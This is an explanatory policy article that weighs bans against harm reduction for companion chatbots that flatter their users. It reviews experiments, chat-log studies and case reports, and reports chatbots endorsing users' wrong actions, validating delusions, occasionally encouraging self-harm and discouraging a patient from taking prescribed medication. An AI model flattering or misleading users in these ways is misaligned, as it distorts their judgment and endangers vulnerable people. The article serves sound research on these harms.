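# Harm reduction and restriction as strategies for companion chatbots that flatter their users

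## What are harm reduction, restriction and flattering companion chatbots?

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship or emotional support. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI build chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general assistants like ChatGPT this way. All of these systems tend to agree with their users and praise them more than the facts justify. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that this changes how users judge themselves and other people.

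Governments and companies that want to prevent such damage can borrow two older strategies. They can restrict the product, as most countries restrict alcohol and tobacco, or they can leave it available and try to make its use less harmful, an approach known in drug policy as harm reduction.

### Harm reduction and restriction

Harm reduction policies aim to lessen the damage an activity does without requiring people to stop it. The textbook example is the needle exchange, which gives clean syringes to people who inject drugs and takes back the used ones. It lowers their chance of catching a virus from someone else's blood, but doesn't make heroin any less addictive.

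Harm reduction was practised before it had that name. In 1926 Humphrey Rolleston, president of Britain's Royal College of Physicians, proposed treating opium addiction with prescribed morphine or heroin, which *Accelerating harm reduction interventions to confront the HIV epidemic* counts among the first harm reduction activities. The modern movement began in Amsterdam in 1984. According to *Harm reduction in the USA*, a large pharmacy in the city centre had stopped selling needles to drug users, and the city started a small exchange to slow the spread of hepatitis B. The National Academies' *Proceedings--Workshop on Needle Exchange and Bleach Distribution Programs* (1994) records that the drug users' union, the "Junkiebond", initiated the exchange.

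When HIV tests became available, they showed that the virus had already infected about a third of injectors in Amsterdam and more than half in Edinburgh and New York, according to *30 Years on Selected Issues in the Prevention of HIV*. Amsterdam handed out 100,000 needles and syringes in 1985 and roughly a million a year by 1991. Britain set up pilot exchanges in several cities, evaluated them quickly and expanded them nationwide. Wodak, Dolan and Vumbaca (2016) recall in *We broke the law and saved lives* that health workers at a Sydney hospital opened Australia's first exchange in November 1986 as an act of civil disobedience, after the state health department had repeatedly refused to approve a pilot. By 2022, 105 countries had harm reduction in their national policies, according to *Community Pharmacy Needle Exchange Programme*.

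Harm reduction aims to limit the harm drugs do to people who will go on using them. The Amsterdam programmes that were easiest to enter gave out methadone, a longer-acting opioid that doctors prescribe in place of heroin, and tolerated clients who kept taking street drugs. A syringe exchange was meant to reduce infections, so it would have failed if they had kept climbing.

Supporters of harm reduction are less united on whether people should eventually stop. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk*, a study of Amsterdam drug users, describes abstinence as the ultimate goal and damage limitation as the policy until then. *Community Pharmacy Needle Exchange Programme* contrasts the aim of reducing the consequences of drug use with the aim of stopping it. The difference hardly matters for syringe provision, since a nurse hands over the syringe either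 way. It matters more for companion chatbots, because it is far from obvious that the average user would be better off without one.

Restriction is any rule that limits who may get a product, when, where or at what price. The strictest form is a total ban. A government can also require a prescription or a licence, set a minimum age, limit opening hours or the number of shops, or tax the product until people buy less of it. Countries often use restriction and harm reduction together. For example, the Netherlands kept heroin illegal while its cities supplied needles. A restriction can also add to the harm that others then have to reduce. The Amsterdam pharmacy's customers presumably kept injecting after it stopped serving them.

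### Who uses companion chatbots

Researchers often define AI companions by what they are designed to do. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems built for sustained social and emotional interaction rather than for answering questions or doing tasks. But people also form relationships with general-purpose assistants, as the same study notes, so a definition based on use, like the one at the start of this section, covers more systems and suits policy better.

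Usage figures vary widely with the question asked. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026, and one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Only 4% said they used them for companionship, according to the chart in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users", but that figure includes anyone who had chatted with an AI for amusement in the past six months. Among these companion users, 20% had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's 4%.

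Surveys of teenagers disagree even more. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that in autumn 2025, 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) had reported a figure about six times that 12%. That survey asked about a type of product, "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", and counted anyone who had used one even once, according to Connecticut Public (2025). So most American teenagers have tried something like a companion, but far fewer use a chatbot for support.

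That smaller group may be growing, or newer survey questions may be identifying more of the people in it. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey in which 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with an AI. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, which found that 33% had used AI as a companion.

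Most use of AI for companionship happens on general-purpose assistants. The clearest evidence comes from a survey of 2,028 UK adults in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Of these, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT and 5% had used a product designed for companionship. American figures are similar. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, though the question covered use for any purpose.

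Heavy use is not necessarily harmful. Nguyen and colleagues read 114 conversations donated by adult users of Replika and Character.AI. In 63% of the conversations, they found behaviour suggestive of emotional overreliance, such as leaving important judgments to the chatbot, and in about 11% they found observable harm. Donated conversations cannot show how common either is in general. But the gap between the two figures fits the case for harm reduction, since a policy that leaves use alone makes sense only if much of the use does little damage.

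### Sycophancy and how training produces it

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user when the facts do not warrant it. Sometimes the facts are easy to check. A chatbot may correctly answer that the capital of Australia is Canberra, then apologise and give way when the user insists it is Sydney.

Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image, and it is harder to catch. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she cancelled on her sister's birthday dinner an hour before it started because she felt tired. Her sister is now furious, and the girl asks whether she is overreacting. A sycophantic chatbot answers that the girl was right to protect her energy and that people who love her will respect her boundaries. A sensible friend might say that feeling tired is understandable, but an hour's notice was short and she should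 probably ring her sister.

The flattering answer takes her side on her word alone and gives her no reason to pick up the phone, though it contains no false statement that anyone could look up. If she had cancelled because she was in hospital, the same reassurance would have been fine, so no list of forbidden phrases can define sycophancy. This will matter for anyone trying to write a rule against it. Users do notice some sycophancy, and 35% of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's respondents said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

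Part of the cause lies in how companies train these systems. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then commonly tune it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in its standard form goes like this:

1. The model generates two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. Raters do this many thousands of times.
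2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every reply a score r, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. The chatbot generates more replies, and an algorithm adjusts it towards the kind that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose raters slightly prefer agreement. When two replies are equally good, they pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. Under the formula in step 2, that preference gives the more flattering reply a score advantage of about 0.2.

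Step 3, however, can turn the raters' slight 55–45 preference into a strong habit in the chatbot. It pushes the model towards high scores, and the main limit is a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In theory, tuning multiplies the model's odds of flattering by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a figure chosen for illustration, a model that flattered half the time before tuning flatters about 88% of the time afterwards.

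Real raters also care about accuracy, which discourages sycophancy when they can check the answer. They can mark down the answer about Sydney, but they never hear from the sister. One would therefore expect this kind of training to correct factual sycophancy more easily than social sycophancy.

*Artificial Sweeteners* (Winecoff, 2025), a commentary on AI governance, likewise argues that the human ratings that make a model less toxic also encourage it to mirror the user's tone and affirm the user's beliefs. Its main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which users reported that the chatbot encouraged them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI quickly withdrew the update, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". The episode shows that one update can sharply change how much a chatbot flatters, but it does not by itself establish that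 human ratings were the cause.

Raters also judge short, isolated exchanges, while a companion chatbot may talk to the same person for months. Kirk and colleagues tested how approval changes over repeated conversations. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make some versions seek a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest, and others avoid one. Participants talked to their version every weekday for four weeks. They rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Seeking a relationship is a different trait from flattery, so the result applies to flattery only by analogy, but it suggests that developers who train on first impressions will make chatbots more charming than users turn out to want.

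### Three points at which policy can act

An access rule restricts who may use a chatbot, for example by setting a minimum age. A product rule requires or prohibits certain behaviour by the chatbot. A user-side measure is a tool or message, such as a reminder, a time limit or a parental control, that affects how the chatbot is used without changing how it behaves. Suppose the girl with the angry sister is fifteen. An access rule could keep her from having the conversation, while a product rule could change the reply she gets. With a user-side measure such as a reminder, she would still read that she was right to protect her energy, and a notice would later suggest a break.

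The most popular chatbots already require users to be at least 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) found that 36% of American nine-year-olds had used one anyway. Given the British figures, an access rule that covered only dedicated companion apps would miss most emotional use. Extending it to general assistants would shut teenagers out of a tool that 54% of them have used for schoolwork, according to McClain and colleagues.

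A product rule against flattery is harder to classify as harm reduction or restriction. It has harm reduction's aim, since anyone who could use the chatbot before can still use it for as long as they like. But it works by prohibition, making it illegal for a company to keep the feature. New York's ban on flattery for minors also has an age cutoff, like an access rule.

Some users enjoy flattery, and for them it may be a good part of a companion chatbot's appeal. Restricting it is therefore more like capping the strength of beer than taking lead out of petrol, which no driver missed. Under a cap, pubs stay open and most customers carry on much as before, but those who came for strong beer may look for it elsewhere. The more of a product's appeal a rule removes, the more the rule works like a ban. A rule that stopped a chatbot from endorsing a user's decision to cancel a dinner would remove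 little of that appeal, while one that forbade any expression of affection would effectively abolish many companion chatbots.

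## How do flattering chatbots affect the people who use them?

After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people feel surer that they were right in a quarrel and less inclined to make up. Researchers have measured smaller effects over several weeks. A few users have become delusional or suicidal during long conversations, but it is hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

### A single conversation about a quarrel

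In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They sent three sets of messages to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People answering such requests endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto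 a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap of 49 percentage points. That is much larger than "49% more often" suggests, since the models would then have endorsed about 87% of the actions in the ordinary advice requests. The figure is also slightly inflated because the Reddit disputes were chosen so that the human rate was zero.

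Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such replies affect their readers. In two, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

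The live conversations were a more realistic test than the imagined disputes, and they produced smaller effects. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) more in the right than the other group did, and half a point (10%) less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, the gaps were 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for repair. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

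Participants nevertheless thought the flattering replies were better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair", probably in part because the flattering replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view, so little prompted readers to consider it.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery would affect people's judgment less if the replies were written in a neutral, machine-like style, or if readers were told that the advice came from an AI rather than a person. Neither change weakened the effect, although readers did trust the supposed AI less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) likewise found no measurable effect from a basic notice that the user is talking to an AI. The harm seems to lie in what the chatbot endorses. If it tells the girl who cancelled on her sister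 that she did the right thing, it would probably mislead her about as much in flat prose as in gushing prose, so a rule against gushing would not prevent the harm.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so the results measure the difference between praise and criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval, and they left out a neutral group. Some of the effect may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. A separate experiment with 1,099 people compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and found that a single conversation neither increased blame of the other person nor reduced attempts to see their side. Blaming someone else differs slightly from feeling in the right, but the result is a reason to doubt that praise explains the whole effect.

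More reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), which compared chatbot advice with no advice. Each of the 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest a sum or how much money to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, some consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic, and some decided alone.

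The ordinary chatbot flattered users, giving 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. People with opposite leanings still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had decided alone, which suggests the chatbot did not push them further the way they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that it would move people further apart. The extra-sycophantic version narrowed the gap less but did not widen it.

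Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts that come with it. This is plausible when users ask about an investment, because a chatbot can offer plenty of facts about it. It is less reassuring when they ask about a quarrel, because the chatbot has only one person's account.

### Three weeks of flattery

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran the 1,099-person experiment to supplement five broader studies with 3,075 participants. The neutral and sycophantic chatbots both used GPT-4o, but a second pass removed any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with this neutral one isolates the effect of affirmation better than comparing it with a critical one.

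In the first study, 228 participants valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from friends and family than from an AI. But when 391 other people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, they rated the sycophantic one much higher for emotional support and recognition of their strengths, and no higher for information.

In a third study, 592 people reported what they expected from a friend, partner or relative after such a conversation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot thought it would take more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). The d value is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small.

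In the longest study, which ran for three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so that flattery could mislead them. Flattery probably has fewer chances to mislead people in everyday use.

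By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The sycophantic group also came to see the chatbot as nearly as good a source of personal advice as friends and family.

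Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that participants were comparing the chatbot with other people. Participants with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. Among those with the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about two-fifths of their lower satisfaction. It is unclear whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversation raised it, because participants without a chatbot did not fill in the weekly surveys.

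Three weeks of flattery did not make people noticeably vain or reclusive. The flattered participants spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them. They were no less intellectually humble than the neutral group and no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. The two groups' general emotional well-being did not differ either.

In the last study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

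So a majority like being flattered, though 45% picked a chatbot that did not flatter them. Users also seem not to want more flattery than they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an objective chatbot lower on respect than a heavily flattering one (3.66 against 4.47 out of 5), but an ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from the flattering versions. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results support Cheng and colleagues' argument that user preferences give companies little reason to reduce flattery, but the results also give companies little reason to increase it.

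### Warmth as a dose

The month-long trials by Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking, which is different from sycophancy. A chatbot can ask about a user's day and still tell her that she treated her sister badly, or it can endorse everything she does in an impersonal tone. The trials are still relevant because companion chatbots often combine the two traits, and because the researchers could adjust the amount of relationship-seeking in measured steps.

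The researchers set the strength of relationship-seeking on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (intensely personal), where 0 left the model unchanged. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their version for five to ten minutes at a time. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one conversation each.

Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship rose with the strength of the trait, peaked at around +0.5, and then fell. At +1, people were put off. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with drugs, where a larger dose typically strengthens dependence. They also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same trait, and the median model from 2025 scored about +0.28, a little below the peak. If the same pattern holds for real companions, a product rule that trimmed only the most effusive behaviour could make a chatbot more attractive by bringing it back towards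 the peak.

The relationship-seeking versions then lost much of their early appeal, but their users became more attached to them. When conversations ended, these users rated their sadness 6 points higher out of 100 than users of the cold versions did. Their sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

For 23% of participants, the wish to continue rose while enjoyment fell. Kirk and colleagues regard this pattern as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional matters. The classification is based on trends in people's own ratings, which are far from enough to diagnose addiction.

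Despite this attachment, after a month, users of the relationship-seeking versions did not differ measurably from users of the cold ones in emotional health (depression, anxiety and well-being) or social health (loneliness and social connection). The relationship-seeking versions lifted mood slightly more, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the lift shrank with repetition. Participants who spent the month discussing their feelings ended up in marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

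### Delusions and self-harm

Trials of this size would almost certainly miss the rarest harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial as large as Ibrahim and colleagues' would include about one such person. Evidence on severe cases comes instead from company data, chat logs and medical records.

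OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15%, partly the same people, show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With some 800 million weekly users at the time, its estimates come to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent. These numbers are rough, and OpenAI warns that false positives are unavoidable when the condition is this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% even if nobody was ill. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of these problems, since any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot.

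Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contained 391,562 messages. Some users believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot had become conscious. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became about seven times as likely to express it too within the next three messages.

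The chatbot responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One user died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

In the 19 users' logs, chatbots endorsed delusions and occasionally encouraged self-harm, but the logs are not enough to show that flattery made anyone ill. The users came forward, or were found through a support group or journalists, because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues had no logs from healthy heavy users for comparison. They also defined sycophancy broadly enough to include summarising what the user had just said.

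Ordinary conversations seem to contain much less flattery, though by a stricter definition. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and looked for sycophancy in those where people had asked for personal guidance. It found some in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). The spirituality figure is worrying because every user in Moore and colleagues' study had talked to the chatbot about awakening, consciousness or similar themes.

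A case report by Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, shows how hard it is to separate a chatbot's effects from other causes. A man in his thirties with no psychiatric history took a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. He talked at length to ChatGPT, which told him, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the likelier cause of his mania and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

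But the chatbot also discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic, olanzapine, and he refused it in the emergency department, citing advice from an AI. A chatbot can therefore do harm in an episode it did not start. His care plan banned ChatGPT and he recovered, but this is weak evidence that the ban helped, because he had also stopped using drugs, begun to sleep and spent weeks in hospital.

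Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She began sending it thousands of messages three months before she reached hospital, but she arrived with a fever, and her doctors also investigated physical illness. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites a patient who relapsed on returning to a chatbot but had also stopped taking antipsychotics.

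The broadest search of medical records so far is *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026). It covered 215,712 patients who received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened a psychosis. This is probably an undercount, since it includes only patients whose clinicians recorded their chatbot use. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and set off new ones in only three.

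Bergson and colleagues point out that 24 of the cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model with a record of sycophancy. But more than half of the study period also came after the release, and chatbot use was growing throughout. The timing is therefore consistent with GPT-4o being unusually dangerous, but also with it just being popular.

The most likely mechanism is a feedback loop. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of a language model played users with varying levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This makes the loop plausible, though a simulated user may be more suggestible than a real one. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause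 or worsen psychosis. That is a fair judgement about proof, but it would be surprising if a chatbot never made matters worse by telling a manic patient that he is not ill.

### Comfort and loneliness

Many users say that a companion chatbot helps them. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from seven Reddit communities. These descriptions contained 11,245 mentions of benefits and 10,852 of harms, and 73% of the interactions involved some form of support. People who post in forums about AI companions are not typical users, but they have the most to lose from a ban.

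Affirmation can matter a lot to someone who gets little of it elsewhere. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for advice, one transgender participant described the search for affirmation in human communities as "long, disheartening, and even transphobic". Other participants distrusted the same agreeableness, and one called the chatbot a "yes man". Reassuring a trans man about his identity need not be sycophancy, since the affirmation may well be warranted, but a crude filter against praise could remove it too.

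Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI companions relieved loneliness. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness before and after their month of conversations and found no improvement from a warmer chatbot. These results are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without reducing it a month later.

The month-long trial also doesn't rule out a lasting benefit for some people. Its participants came from the general population, so many had little loneliness to relieve, and it mainly compared two kinds of chatbot. A better test would recruit lonely people and give half of them no chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues report two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which the heaviest chatbot users were lonelier and more isolated, but lonely people presumably also have more reason to talk to a chatbot.

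Chatbots designed for therapy may do better. Moore and colleagues mention a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with such a chatbot than on a waiting list. That result does not apply to a general assistant or a simulated girlfriend, but it suggests that a chatbot can offer support without leaving people worse off.

### Who is most at risk

Flattering chatbots probably pose the greatest risk of delusions to people in the early stages of a psychotic illness. Of Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI harmlessly. People in a first episode usually do not know they are at risk, so a rule barring people with a diagnosis of psychosis would come too late for many of them.

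Dohnány and colleagues add several other groups. People prone to psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, isolated people have fewer friends to question a strange idea, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that never rejects them. These are reasonable inferences from general psychology, but no trial with chatbots has confirmed them yet.

The milder effects do not seem confined to a vulnerable group. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI did not react more strongly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had more effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, while controlling for age, sex and personality made little difference. The lack of evidence on teenagers is a large gap, because many laws concern them. The long trials all recruited adults, and the average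 age in Cheng and colleagues' studies was 38.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude for exchanges that could seriously distort a user's view of reality, for instance by confirming the user's belief that others were persecuting them. They found such exchanges in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The exchanges were more common when users showed signs of vulnerability. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for this or similar harm received more approval than average, so user complaints are a poor way to find them.

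For most people, the average effects are small. Judging from the published confidence intervals, one live conversation with a flattering chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' study raised people's conviction that they were right by a substantial amount, roughly 0.6 standard deviations, but lowered their willingness to make amends by only about a quarter of one. The researchers measured both immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how many participants had changed their minds a week later. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, three weeks of flattery lowered participants' social satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations. Even an effect that small could add up across hundreds of millions of users, or over the years some people spend with a companion, but no trial has yet followed anyone for longer than about a month.

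## How can bans and harm reduction be compared?

A ban works mainly by cutting the number of people who use a product, while harm reduction makes each use less damaging. Both can go wrong, so a fair comparison has to ask how much harm is left under each. In 2001 Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter, two American drug policy researchers, suggested a simple way to calculate this, which the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) gives as:

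Total harm = harmfulness (per use) × intensity (per user) × prevalence (of use)

For companion chatbots, total harm is prevalence (the number of users) times intensity (the conversations each user has in a month) times the average harm per conversation. Harm includes damage to other people and the costs of the policy itself, such as enforcement. MacCoun and Martin (2008), in *Drug Use and Drug Policy in a Prohibition Regime*, calculate this product separately for each type of harm and then add the results.

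A ban or a minimum age reduces the number of users. A daily time limit reduces conversations per user, and a rule against flattery reduces the harm per conversation. Governments can combine these strategies, as MacCoun argues in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998).

In drug debates, each side tends to focus on only one factor, either the amount of use or the harm per use. *Will drug use rise?* (Murkin, 2016), a report for the British reform charity Transform, concedes that reformers are often reluctant to ask whether looser laws would increase use. Supporters of prohibition rarely consider that a large enough fall in harm per use could make up for such an increase.

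Counting users alone can be misleading about harm. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) describes a period when American surveys found far fewer cocaine users while emergency departments recorded many more cocaine cases. Because fewer than 4% of the people who used cocaine in a year sought emergency help, a small group could get into worse trouble while a much larger group of casual users quit.

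### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a million people each have 20 conversations a month with a flattering chatbot, and every 1,000 conversations cause one unit of harm, such as a friendship that ends because the chatbot told someone not to apologise. That makes 20 million conversations and 20,000 units of harm a month.

Now suppose a ban ends 60% of this use, and the other 40% moves to services that are three times as harmful, perhaps because they operate from abroad and ignore safety rules. This switch from a restricted product to another is called substitution. The total harm is then 24,000 units, which is more than before the ban.

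Reforming the chatbot instead halves the harm per conversation. Use then grows by 10% because people think the chatbot has become safer, a response known as risk compensation. This leaves 11,000 units of harm, compared with 10,000 if use had not grown.

| Policy | Conversations a month | Harm per 1,000 conversations | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 million | 1 | 20,000 |
| Ban | 8 million | 3 | 24,000 |
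| Reform | 22 million | 0.5 | 11,000 |

If a share d of the original use moves to the worse services, the ban leaves 20,000 × 3 × d = 60,000d units. The ban therefore beats the reform, which leaves 11,000 units, only if d is under about 18%, and it beats doing nothing only if d is under 33%.

More generally, the ban does less harm than the reform when d × k < h × g. Here k is how harmful the replacement services are relative to the original chatbot, h is the fraction of harm per conversation that remains after the reform, and g is use after the reform relative to use before it. In the example, d × k is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and h × g is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55.

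Changing one assumption can reverse the result. If 40% of use still moves to replacement services but they are only as harmful as the original, the ban leaves 8,000 units, less harm than under the reform. The ban also does better if the services are three times as harmful but only 10% of use moves to them, leaving 6,000 units.

The reform might also be weak. If companies reduce harm per conversation by 10% and use grows by 10%, total harm falls by only 1%, to 19,800. With slightly more growth, total harm would rise. Halving the harm per conversation would be much safer, because use would have to double to cancel the gain.

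The share d is measured in conversations, and it can differ greatly from the share of people. MacCoun and Martin note that most drug users consume little, while a few consume a lot and account for much of the harm. Suppose 100,000 of the million chatbot users have 100 conversations a month each, and that these make up half of all conversations. If all the light users obey the ban and all the heavy users evade it, 90% of the people stop, but half of the conversations move to the worse services. The ban then leaves 30,000 units.

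### How substitution and risk compensation undo the gains

Substitution can cancel the benefit of a reform as well as a ban. Suppose the reformed chatbot is half as harmful as the original but so much duller that 20% of conversations move to the services that are three times as harmful as the original. The remaining conversations produce 8,000 units of harm and those that move produce 12,000, so the total is 20,000, the same as before the reform.

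A company that cut flattery and changed nothing else could lose some users to a rival, since Cheng and colleagues' participants liked the flattering chatbot better. But users care about other things too. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred the newer GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o, and those who had used GPT-5.2 were 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose to keep the same chatbot. A company might therefore keep its users by reducing flattery in the same update that makes the chatbot more useful.

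Making chatbots less flattering could even increase their use. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them stopped confiding in it and used it only for practical tasks. They might start confiding in it again if the flattery stopped. That would be good for them if the chatbot now gave sound advice, but bad if its bias had only become harder to notice.

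The best-known test of risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers in safer cars took enough extra risks to more than cancel the benefit. The Institute of Medicine concludes that later research refuted this. Drivers did speed more, but deaths still fell, and one study estimated that air bags cut them by 14% to 26%. However, part of the danger shifted from people inside the car to pedestrians and cyclists, whose deaths rose.

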